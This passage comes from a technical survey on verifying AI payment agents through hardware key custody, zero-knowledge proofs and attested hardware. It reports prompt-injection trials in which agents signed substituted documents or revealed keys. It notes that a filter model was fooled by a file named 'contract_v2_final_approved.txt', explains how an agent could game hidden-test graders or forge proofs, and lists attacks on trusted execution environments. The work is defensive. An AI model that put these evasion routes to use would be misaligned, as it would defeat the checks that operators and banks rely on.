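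The receiving service then checks for itself that the challenge is fresh, the signature is valid and the mandate permits the action. It also checks that a counter has increased since the last request, because a repeated value suggests that somebody has cloned the key. Finally, it compares the key's level of protection with the level it requires.

| Assurance level | Protection of the key | Consequence for the payment company |
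|---|---|---|
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime | An administrator can neither copy the key nor quietly change the software that uses it, if the hardware holds |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, on a host that is not isolated | An administrator cannot copy the key but may be able to request signatures |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store, or only a cloud platform's identity for the program | An administrator may be able to copy the key |
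| AL0 | Software | Any program that can read the file or memory can copy the key |

At AL2, the authenticator signs a request only if it comes from a process that the authenticator launched. Most desktop systems make this check in software, and Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator can defeat it. A bank that distrusts the company should therefore require AL3 for large transfers.

Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements. He compares the design with five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and expects it would have blocked three and contained two. In one incident, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. With keys in hardware, the malware would have found no credentials on disk. These are his own judgements about incidents he selected, so they are much weaker evidence than a test.

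### Hardware keystores and the confused deputy

Keeping a key in secure hardware does not control who can get signatures from it. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) studied agents that sign documents and code with a hardware keystore, a device that signs data without ever releasing its key, in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*. Once an agent has a valid session, the device signs whatever it receives. It cannot distinguish the operator's request from one produced by a hidden instruction. Security researchers call such a component a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

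Sambrook and Sovio measured the problem with three language models and AgentDojo-style hidden instructions. The agents signed a substituted document in 22.2% of 72 trials when the key was in a keystore with no further checks. They revealed the key in 22.2% of 36 trials when it was in an ordinary file. In a further group of trials, the agent was asked to sign something before its main task. Across all 144 trials, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the full defence and never with it. A fourth model refused nearly all the hidden instructions by itself, so the researchers left it out of the total.

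The keystore prevents theft of the key, and a hash check prevents another document from being substituted for the one the agent should sign. The operator registers the correct document's hash before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent cannot register hashes. Software in front of the keystore then rejects any document with a different hash, without using a language model to decide.

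Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same method for payments, with the amount and recipient registered before the agent reads the invoice. The paying company often already has this information from a purchase order. Its verifier could record the expected amount and the supplier's account when the company places the order, then approve only a transfer that matches. An invoice that adds an unexpected freight charge would go to a person.

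Some tasks leave nothing to register in advance, such as when the operator asks an agent to sign whatever in its inbox needs a signature. For these, the design uses a second language model as a filter and then asks a person to decide. The filter receives the user's request and facts about the proposed action, including the file's name but not its content. In tests where the user had named a contract, the filter blocked every substitute file with an unrelated name. When the substitute was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it blocked none in 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on the person for security, not the filter. Their tests do not show how well people would decide, because nobody answered the requests in the attack trials and the system rejected them after a timeout.

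Most of the evaluation used a software emulator of a keystore, and the functional tests also ran on a real TPM. A signature without the filter took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM. With the filter, it took between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and the filter handled fewer than one request per second however many agents were waiting. That would still be enough for a few hundred invoices a day.

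The researchers also warn that if a standard command-line tool can use the same key directly, an agent with access to that tool can get signatures without meeting any of the checks. People and agents therefore need separate keys, and the bank should register a public key only if its private half belongs to the verifier alone.

### Where mediation can still fail

Many services do not check signatures on individual actions. Instead, they accept a password or access token that anyone with a copy can use. The verifier can hide the token from the agent, but the service cannot detect whether another copy exists, so complete mediation again depends on the whole deployment. Ganesan's authenticator can fetch tokens for such services without showing them to the model, but it rates the resulting actions no higher than AL1.

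Old credentials cause a related problem, since installing a verifier does not cancel them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often remain valid for a long time and permit far more than one task requires. In one of the five incidents he describes, an agent had a single token for every code repository its user could reach, and a hidden instruction in a public repository led it to publish the contents of private ones. When the bank registers $pk$, it can cancel all earlier payment credentials for the account.

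A permitted tool can also have effects that nobody considered when they approved it. Suppose the tool that the invoice agent uses to update suppliers' contact details can also change their account numbers. The agent could change a number and then request an ordinary payment. The verifier would approve the payment because it matches the altered record, and the transfer would have a valid signature. The company can prevent this by requiring a separate verdict for each change to the supplier list.

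Some agents start helper agents to share their work. A monitor such as Kairos or Tether does not follow a helper that runs on another machine, but with key custody, the helper still needs the verifier's signature before the bank will pay. Ganesan allows an agent to pass on only part of its own mandate and requires attestation for each helper's key. He restricts services, actions and expiry but doesn't mention a shared spending total. Ten helpers that could each pay 50,000 euros could together pay 500,000 unless the verifier tracked their combined spending.

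Agenra keeps such counts. It deducts each attempt from the count before the tool runs and does not add it back after a failure. This rule is sensible for payments. A connection can break after the bank has executed a transfer but before the agent receives confirmation, so an agent that tried again might pay twice.

An action's arguments can also change between the check and the execution. A verifier might approve a transfer stored in a file, and the agent might edit the file before another program sends it. Agenra prevents this by storing each value so that nobody can edit it and tying each approval to one exact call. In its example, an agent emails a report, and Agenra rejects an old approval if the text has changed or if the agent has produced the same text again. The verdict token gives the bank similar protection. Once the bank has compared the token with the transfer, only a fault or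 an intruder in the bank's own systems could change the payment.

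## Cryptographic proofs of the verifier's computation

A verdict token convinces the bank only if it trusts the processor to have kept the signing key away from the agent. A cryptographic proof can remove that dependence. Instead of showing which machine ran the verifier, the company shows that the verdict $y$ is what the approved verifier $V$ returns for this transfer:

$$V(x, w) = y$$

Here $x$ is the input the bank can see, such as the amount and account number, and $w$ is the input the company keeps private, such as its supplier list.

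- A commitment is a short value that fixes a program, a list or a set of model weights, so that nobody can exchange it later without detection. A hash is the simplest example.
- A proof system is sound if nobody can produce an acceptable proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation.
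- A proof has zero knowledge if the person who checks it learns nothing about $w$ except that the statement is true.

### One proof, from commitment to checking

Suppose the payment verifier is a rule of about ten lines that approves a transfer if the amount is at most 50,000 euros and the account is on the supplier list, which the company does not want to show the bank. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can prove that somebody ran such a rule correctly. It executes an ordinary program and turns the execution into a proof. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of this process.

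The audit firm compiles the rule and publishes a commitment $C_V$ to the program. The company builds a Merkle tree from its 2,048 supplier accounts by hashing each account, then hashing the results in pairs until a single root $C_L$ remains. The bank stores $C_V$ and $C_L$. The prover needs only the 11 sibling hashes along the path to the root to show that an account is on the list.

**Translate the program into equations.** A zkVM does this for every processor instruction. Written out directly, the limit check for an amount $a$ requires sixteen numbers $b_0, \dots, b_{15}$ such that

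$$50{,}000 - a = \sum_{i=0}^{15} 2^i b_i, \qquad b_i(b_i - 1) = 0$$

The second equation forces each $b_i$ to be 0 or 1, so the difference must lie between 0 and 65,535. For the transfer of 48,200 euros, the difference is 1,800, so suitable bits exist.

The arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$, so negative numbers wrap around to large positive ones, which can create a loophole. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, uses $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$. For a payment of 482,000 euros, the limit minus the amount is −432,000, which wraps to 2,130,274,433. That number does not fit in 16 bits, so the check fails, as it should. If a programmer had mistakenly allowed 31 bits, the number would fit and the bank would accept a proof for a payment far above the limit. Much of Solberg's work is showing that no equation in his system can wrap in this way.

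**Prove.** The prover runs the rule, records every intermediate value and commits to this record. It then combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if the record is correct. If the record is wrong, the polynomial has some degree $d$ and is zero at no more than $d$ points. A random point from a set $F$ therefore misses the error with probability at most

$$\frac{d}{|F|}$$

This is less than $2^{-104}$ for a degree of one million and a set of $2^{124}$ points, the size Solberg uses for most challenges. The prover must commit before it learns the point, because otherwise it could construct a record that fits that point. To avoid exchanging messages with the bank, the prover derives each point from a hash of everything it has committed to so far.

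To check the proof, the bank takes the amount and account from the transfer it is about to execute, adds the nonce it issued, and recomputes the random points. It then checks a small number of opened values against the commitments and the equations. If everything agrees, the bank accepts the verdict without having seen the supplier list.

### Integrity without isolation

An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the rule can change the code, but the resulting record won't satisfy the equations for $C_V$. The agent can also run the genuine rule and build the proof itself. The bank can still accept that proof, because the verdict is the one the approved rule gives for those inputs. Integrity therefore doesn't require physical separation, and the agent has no signing key to steal.

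The bank still depends on the hash function, the translation into equations, and its own checking program. The prover's software is less critical, since a faulty prover cannot make a sound checking program accept a false statement. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for language models, has two checking programs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the team wrote a slow one in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, in C++, has no such guarantee but gave the same answer as the slow one on every test proof. A cautious bank could run the slow program on its largest transfers.

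Proofs are useful when the company wants to hide something or when the computation is too large to repeat. The bank doesn't need a proof for a ten-line rule with no private input, because it can run the code itself.

#### What the agent can still do

A proof shows that *some* private input makes the rule return "approve". If the bank had not stored $C_L$, the agent could invent a supplier list containing a fraudster's account, run the genuine rule on it and produce a valid proof. So every private input needs a commitment that the agent cannot replace, and somebody has to approve changes to the list. Even then, the list or the invoice may be false, which a proof of the verifier's computation cannot detect.

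The rule also doesn't account for earlier payments, so an agent that asks the bank for a second nonce can prove the same invoice valid again. To prevent a double payment, the record of paid invoices must be an input to the rule, and the bank must hold the latest commitment to that record.

Secrecy still requires running the verifier and the prover where the agent cannot read their data. A zero-knowledge proof hides the private input from the bank, but whoever builds the proof needs all of it, so an agent that builds the proof learns the fraud thresholds. The same applies to a grader that checks an agent's program with hidden tests. An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes only those tests, and the proof that the grader ran correctly will still be valid.

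A proof also doesn't show that the company checked every payment against the rule, so the bank has to refuse transfers that come without a proof, just as it refuses those without verdict tokens.

### Proving a language model's verdict

The same method works for a language model, with a commitment to the weights as well as the program, but the computation is far larger. The limit check above needs 17 equations. Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion values and makes 700 billion table lookups for a model with 32 billion parameters and 16,384 tokens of text. For steps such as rounding and exponentials, the prover uses the lookups to show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The lookup argument counts uses modulo $p$, so a false entry used exactly $p$ times would count as zero. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of fewer than $p$.

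Until recently, generating these proofs was far too slow for most agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a May paper on agents and blockchains, reports that the best system took roughly 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, while applications that agents use often need answers in under a second. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
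|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one processor core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request on average on one GPU | 18.8 MB | 21 s on one processor thread |

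According to Solberg, FlashProve reaches its average speed in batches of 24 requests. If all the proofs in a batch finish together, each request waits nearly four minutes. Both systems also use much more computing power than ordinary inference. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead per GPU is 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load.

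Published speeds should be read with some caution. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran the public version of zkLLM with a different configuration. The run took about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, roughly 1.9 times what zkLLM's developers had reported for a 13-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that another figure, 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and does not describe the experiment. Solberg has released Sable's code and measurement scripts, so others can check his figures.

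#### Ten lines against 32 billion parameters

A payment company with 300 invoices a day could use Sable if each invoice, its purchase order and the reply together fitted into 4,096 tokens. One GPU would need 7.7 hours to produce each day's proofs, which would cost about 19 dollars at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents each. The bank would receive nearly 40 gibibytes of proofs and need 95 minutes of processor time to check them. Proving and checking would delay a single transfer by a little under two minutes, plus the time to send the proof. That delay is tolerable for an invoice but too long for an agent that needs a verdict before every click in a browser.

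Proving the limit rule should take far less computation. The largest part of the work is probably the path through the supplier list, which needs about a dozen hashes. Solberg's separate circuit for a hash function takes 2.8 microseconds per hashing step on a GPU, not counting the time to commit to the data. A zkVM adds work for every instruction and a fixed overhead for each proof, so a delay of seconds seems more realistic than microseconds. Small neural networks fall in between. Solberg reports that the system in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. A fraud classifier of that size might be a sensible compromise.

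Sable proves an integer version of the model, which the company must actually use, and this can affect the verdict. On a standard text collection, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with the original's 83.2%. These losses are modest, but the company would have to measure fraud detection on the integer version. Sable also lacks zero knowledge, so its proofs reveal parts of the computation to the bank. The bank could reconstruct secret weights after about 19,000 proofs, or about two months at 300 invoices a day. This does not matter if the model's weights are public.

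FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about the reply. By default, a proof shows only that one token is the most likely to follow the text before it. This suits a verifier that answers with the single word "approve" or "reject". If the verifier first writes out its reasoning, the company could replace that reasoning with text that favours the supplier, then prove that "approve" is the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard than being the most likely choice. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits: the 1,024-token window, which is short for an invoice with attachments, and the time a proof takes, which could leak information about the weights.

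### Why repeating the computation gives different answers

An auditor could avoid this overhead by running the same model on the same invoice and comparing the answers. But two honest runs on GPUs may disagree, because computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, since $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

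A GPU splits each long sum among many parallel units. The order of addition depends on the software and on how many other requests the GPU is processing, so the same invoice may produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. The reply usually stays the same, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then builds on a different text. An auditor who required identical replies would therefore sometimes accuse an honest company.

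Integer arithmetic removes the problem, because integer sums come out the same in any order as long as they do not overflow. Both Sable and FlashProve use integer models for this reason. But companies that already serve a floating-point model cannot simply add proofs to it. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model, and none matched the integer model's preferred token at every position.

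Random sampling also causes differences, and a company can exploit it by repeating a request until the verifier approves. Sable derives the random choices from a number that the client supplies, so each request has only one correct reply. The bank would have to supply that number and refuse to issue a new one after a rejection.

### Sampling, re-execution and dispute

Some methods that need less computation accept small numerical differences. Solberg describes TOPLOC, which records a fingerprint of the model's internal values during the original run. An auditor who has the weights repeats the computation and checks whether its values are close enough to the fingerprint. This would suit an audit firm with a copy of the payment verifier, but not a bank that lacks the weights. The auditor also needs the full text of the request, so the company gives up some confidentiality.

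Other schemes recompute only when somebody objects. Two parties who disagree compare intermediate results until they find the first step on which they differ, and a referee recomputes only that step. At least one party must be honest and have the weights, and the arithmetic must be deterministic, or two honest parties could get different results. For payments, the delay is a greater obstacle, because the bank may be unable to recover a completed transfer and so has to hold the money until the period for objections ends.

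A company can also commit to the whole computation and open only random parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests this on the same 7-billion-parameter model as zkLLM. Committing to all the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM's full proof, and checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. The proof was larger, at 3.4 MB. This would be fast enough even for an agent that acts every second, but the opened values cover only selected paths through the network, so cheating that changes a small part elsewhere may go undetected.

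Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, combines sampling with zero knowledge and leaves ordinary floating-point inference unchanged. The provider proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct within the rounding error that the hardware should produce. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ samples catch it with probability

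$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, ten samples would catch 99.9% of single attempts. Song uses 105 in each of three groups because a cheater can retry until the random choices miss the faulty blocks.

The threshold protects customers checking that they received the model they paid for, because a provider who substitutes a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. It protects the bank poorly, because at the default settings a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens with no guarantee of detection. Changing "reject" to "approve" alters only one token in a 200-token reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the overhead 6.6 times and still allows that change. The company could instead have the verifier reply with only the verdict, so that any change would exceed the threshold.

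Song's prototype is also slow for now, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. In calibration tests on larger models, however, it rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks, which suggests that a check with tolerances can work on real hardware.

### Proving where web data came from

A proof of the verifier's computation does not show that data the verifier used from an outside website is authentic. Suppose the verifier looks up a new supplier's account number in an online business register. The company can save the register's reply, but the saved copy does not prove to the bank that the register sent it. TLS encrypts the connection with keys that both ends hold, so the company could forge a reply and encrypt it with those keys.

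Methods known as zkTLS close this gap by splitting the client's half of the connection between two parties. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, TLSNotary, which requires no changes to the register. The company and a notary jointly hold the keys, so neither can complete the connection alone. The notary helps encrypt and decrypt the exchange but never sees the unencrypted text. At the end, it signs a commitment to the exchange, and the company can reveal selected parts, such as the supplier's account number, while hiding its own password.

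The bank must trust the notary not to help the company forge a reply. The bank could act as the notary, since the notary learns nothing about the contents, but it would then have to take part in every lookup. TLSNotary also assumes that the website is honest. It shows only what the register returned, and that entry may be wrong.

The same method can work for a verifier that uses an outside provider's model. As with the AEGIS relay, the bank would learn what the provider's server returned but not which model produced it.

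### A separate proof method for each component

Agents and verifiers often combine local code, outside models and web data, and no single method covers them all well. Binding Agent ID, a design by Lin and colleagues, focuses on the code. It uses a commitment to an agent's program as the agent's identity on a blockchain. Before two agents do business, each presents a zkVM proof that it is running its registered program and that its registered owner, identified by biometrics, is operating it. This could stop a company from quietly replacing a registered verifier. But if the program gets its verdict from an outside model, that verdict is only an input to the proof, which doesn't cover the model's computation.

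*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) produces one proof for an agent's whole transcript. For one coding-assistant run, generating the proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), by Grigor and colleagues, instead assigns each component its own proof method.

VET starts from an Agent Identity Document. For each component, the document names the model or service and the method for checking it, along with details such as the notary's public key. It also contains hashes of the small programs that build requests and interpret replies. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity. Each output comes with a record of the steps that led to it and a proof for every step. Whoever checks the output verifies each proof and confirms that the steps fit together.

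Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound if all its parts are. Each method withstands a certain class of attackers, and the combination withstands only attackers who belong to all of these classes:

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{agent}} = \text{Adv}_{\text{core}} \cap \bigcap_{t} \text{Adv}_t$$

where "core" is the language model and $t$ runs over the tools. Someone who can break the notary for one price feed can therefore falsify part of the record, however strong the other proofs are.

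VET was implemented for agents that call commercial models and tested with both TLSNotary and a relay inside a trusted execution environment. For GPT-4o, a direct request took 2.18 seconds, one through the relay 2.29 and one through TLSNotary 3.30. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a TLSNotary request took 7.30 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation and the notary must process all of it. A payment verifier that handles each invoice separately would avoid this growth. The delay TLSNotary adds depends on the length of the text and hardly on the size of the model, whereas the computation needed to prove inference depends on both.

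The researchers built a trading agent called VeriTrade as a demonstration. It fetches public market data through the attested relay and uses TLSNotary for the model's trading decision, because that request contains a secret access key. A decision with its proof took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. Using the relay for both would have reduced this to 4.2 seconds, but would have relied on the relay's hardware to keep the key secret.

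Grigor and colleagues judged in 2025 that full proofs were practical only for networks up to about the size of GPT-2. Sable and FlashProve have since made that judgement outdated. Hardware attestation still adds much less overhead, which Grigor and colleagues put at no more than about 30% for a model that runs locally.

VET does not guarantee freshness, so a company could reuse an old proof. It also cannot stop a host from withholding results, so a company could ask the model ten times whether an invoice is genuine and show the bank only the one approval, with a valid proof. The bank could prevent reuse by requiring its nonce in the request to the model. To stop the company from choosing among answers, the bank would also have to accept only one answer for each invoice and treat a missing answer as a rejection.

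An identity document for the payment verifier could list a zkVM proof for the spending limit and the supplier list, TLSNotary for lookups in the business register, and attested hardware for a small model that evaluates the invoice's wording. An attacker who compromised the hardware could forge the model's output, but could not raise the limit or add an account to the list.

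## Attacks on attested hardware and whom it still protects against

Apart from the cryptographic proofs, the bank's evidence about the payment verifier consists of statements that a processor signed. These statements are reliable only under four conditions.

- Nobody has extracted the key that signs it.
- The firmware that measures the verifier and produces the report works correctly.
- The manufacturer is honest. It certifies only genuine chips and hasn't kept copies of their keys.
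- Nobody has attached equipment to the machine.

Since 2025, researchers have extracted keys, exploited firmware flaws and attacked current servers with cheap circuit boards. It is harder to examine whether the manufacturer is honest. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) calls AMD's security processor and the hardware beneath it "completely proprietary black boxes". The bank can choose which manufacturer to trust, but it can do little to check whether that trust is deserved.

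### Attacks on the memory bus

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data because anyone who opens the case can reach the wires that carry it. An attacker can tap those wires with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used one to learn which memory addresses an enclave accessed. The enclave used SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of an application instead of a whole virtual machine.

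The attacks of 2025 went much further, partly because the encryption is deterministic. As *TEE Anchor* explains, the stored value depends only on a key $k$, the physical address $a$ and the data $d$:

$$c = E_k(a, d)$$

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same $c$. Someone who watches the bus can notice when a value recurs and gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents.

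Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used such a dictionary in WireTap, an attack on SGX in servers with DDR4 memory, the previous generation. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. According to SecurityWeek, their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000. Researchers from the same universities then built TEE.fail for DDR5, the memory in current servers, at a similar cost. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they obtained keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

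Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, can change memory as well as read it. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. Keysight (2025) reports that the interposer cost under $50, gave the researchers full access to the memory of SGX enclaves, and let them forge attestation for AMD's confidential virtual machines. The attack works only on DDR4 memory.

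In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) brought this kind of active attack to DDR5. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly and cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. A company could use this to run a doctored payment verifier whose report contains the measurement $R$ that the audit firm published. The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. Somebody has to visit the server once to install the interposer, which takes minutes, and the rest of the attack is done in software. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

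The manufacturers have responded that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability identifier for WireTap and Battering RAM, and noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Both positions match the companies' documentation, but a bank whose customer owns the server is still exposed to these attacks.

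Intel recommends a stronger memory mode against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this mode would stop an attacker from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but the attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. A full repair would require a new encryption engine inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted attacks on deterministic encryption because its encryption changed with every write, and that Intel discontinued that version partly because it was slow.

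### Attacks from the host's software

Other attacks require control of the server's hypervisor, and sometimes of its BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), but no physical tampering. AMD can't call these attacks out of scope, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect virtual machines from the hypervisor and the BIOS.

StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets a hostile host disturb a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that one faulty signature can be enough to recover an RSA-2048 private key. If a payment verifier signs its verdicts with RSA, an attacker who recovered its key could approve any transfer.

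Fabricked and Mior, two attacks from ETH Zurich, interfere with the processor while it sets up its memory protections, so the setup appears to succeed but part of the protection is missing. Fabricked gave the host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Mior does much the same through a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, although they tested only one processor. In another test, a malicious virtual machine presented the measurement of a harmless one.

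Skyfall, published in the same week of November as Mior, only reads data. Its developers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they had changed the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could avoid changing the kernel by stepping through the victim's execution.

Shen and Qin's attack goes deepest, because it reaches the secret from which an AMD processor derives its signing keys. AMD designed this derivation to limit the damage from old firmware. Each chip has a root seed $s_{255}$, and every lower firmware version gets a seed further down a chain of hashes:

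$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware version $v$ signs with a key derived from the seed $s_v$. It can compute the seeds of older versions, but it would have to invert the hash function to get a newer one. Someone who takes over old firmware therefore can't sign as an updated machine. On EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using only software. With it they could compute the key for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

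AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. This reply is unconvincing, since AMD's remedy for that flaw was to let customers check the firmware version in the attestation report, and an attacker with the root seed can sign a report with any version number.

| Attack | What it broke | Access and equipment | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
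| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX memory; SEV-SNP attestation (DDR4) | Interposer, under $50 | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX attestation key (DDR4) | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrets in TDX and SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys (DDR5) | Interposer, under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Correct execution inside SEV-SNP machines | Control of the host | Processor updates in July and October 2025 |
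| Fabricked, April 2026 | SEV-SNP memory and attestation | Hypervisor and BIOS | Firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin, May 2026 | Root seed of EPYC Milan | Host software and the stored firmware | No action on the seed |
| DDRop, September 2026 | TDX memory and attestation; some effect on SGX and SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Interposer, $159, and control of the host | Out of scope |
| Mior, November 2026 | SEV-SNP memory and attestation | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Firmware dated August; platform updates planned for December |
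| Skyfall, November 2026 | Secrets in SEV-SNP machines | Hypervisor | Processor update dated August; platform updates planned for November |

Intel's SGX and TDX have also had numerous flaws, including attacks on their attestation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The many AMD entries therefore don't show that Intel's processors are safer.

### What a stolen signing key can do

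An attacker who extracts the processor's attestation key can sign reports about verifiers that don't exist, whereas breaking into the verifier's machine only lets them misuse that one verifier.

Suppose the company extracts the attestation key from one of its old servers. On an ordinary laptop, it runs a short script that generates its own key pair and approves every transfer. When the bank sends a nonce, the script uses the extracted key to sign a report containing the expected measurement $R$, the nonce and the hash of the script's public key. The certificates lead to the manufacturer's root, the measurement and nonce are correct, and the hash matches the public key, so the bank's checking program, working correctly, accepts a laptop that has never run the approved verifier. Better rules for tying reports to connections wouldn't help, because the company decides what goes into the report.

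The key still works after the break-in. The company could return the old server to normal use, or sell the key to other companies that want false reports. SC Media notes that a key stolen with WireTap could let attackers infiltrate Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that rely on SGX to keep their contracts confidential.

A stolen processor key also undermines attestation for GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers could use such keys to run AI workloads without the protection that NVIDIA's confidential computing should provide. An attacker does not need the GPU's own key, because they can combine a genuine GPU report with a false report about the virtual machine that controls the GPU. Even if the GPU's side of the connection is encrypted, the host can read the invoices and alter the verdicts in that virtual machine.

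### Who can carry out these attacks

An agent confined to its own virtual machine can't carry out any of the attacks in the table by itself, because each requires control of the host or physical access to the hardware. The agent would first have to break out of its virtual machine, and even then it would control only the host it was on. The company can make an attack much harder by placing the verifier on a different host, an inexpensive precaution that also protects against future flaws of this kind.

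The operator's power depends on where the servers are. A company that rents virtual machines in a public cloud controls neither the hypervisor nor the BIOS and can't open the case. The cloud provider can do all of this, but it probably has no interest in one customer's supplier payments. The bank then has good protection against a dishonest company, as long as the company can't recruit someone at the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors and anyone who handles the hardware in transit among the people who could install an interposer.

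A company that owns the server controls the host, has physical access to the machine and can take as long as it needs. The parts for the attack cost less than $200, far less than a single transfer of 48,200 euros, and the DDRop designs and code are public. The attack still takes considerable skill. But if the bank's only protection against the company is a report from the company's own server, the bank should keep phoning the finance department.

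### When an ordinary server is enough

A sceptic could argue that most organisations don't need attested hardware for a verifier. If the operator is trustworthy and the danger comes from the agent, an ordinary separate server isolates the verifier just as well. The server's host can read everything, but the operator owns the host. The Mior researchers told The Hacker News that their attack gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already trust their host. The operator can also inspect its own server directly. For such an operator, attestation mainly produces evidence for outsiders, and it slows software and adds firmware and appraisers with their own bugs.

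This argument holds for a company that only wants to protect itself from its own agent. Such a company would do better to spend its money on keeping payment credentials away from the agent than on confidential computing.

The bank, however, can't inspect the server and has no particular reason to believe the company. With an ordinary server, the bank couldn't tell if the company switched the verifier off. Even an honest company may have a dishonest administrator, and an attested machine in someone else's data centre limits what that person can change without the bank's knowledge.

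Attestation is therefore most useful when the relying party distrusts the operator but trusts whoever has physical control of the machine. If the company insists on keeping the machine in its own server room, the bank might do better to run the verifier itself, or to make the company liable for every transfer the verifier should have stopped. Liability protects the bank even if the processor is compromised, as long as the company can pay.

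### Updates and revoked keys

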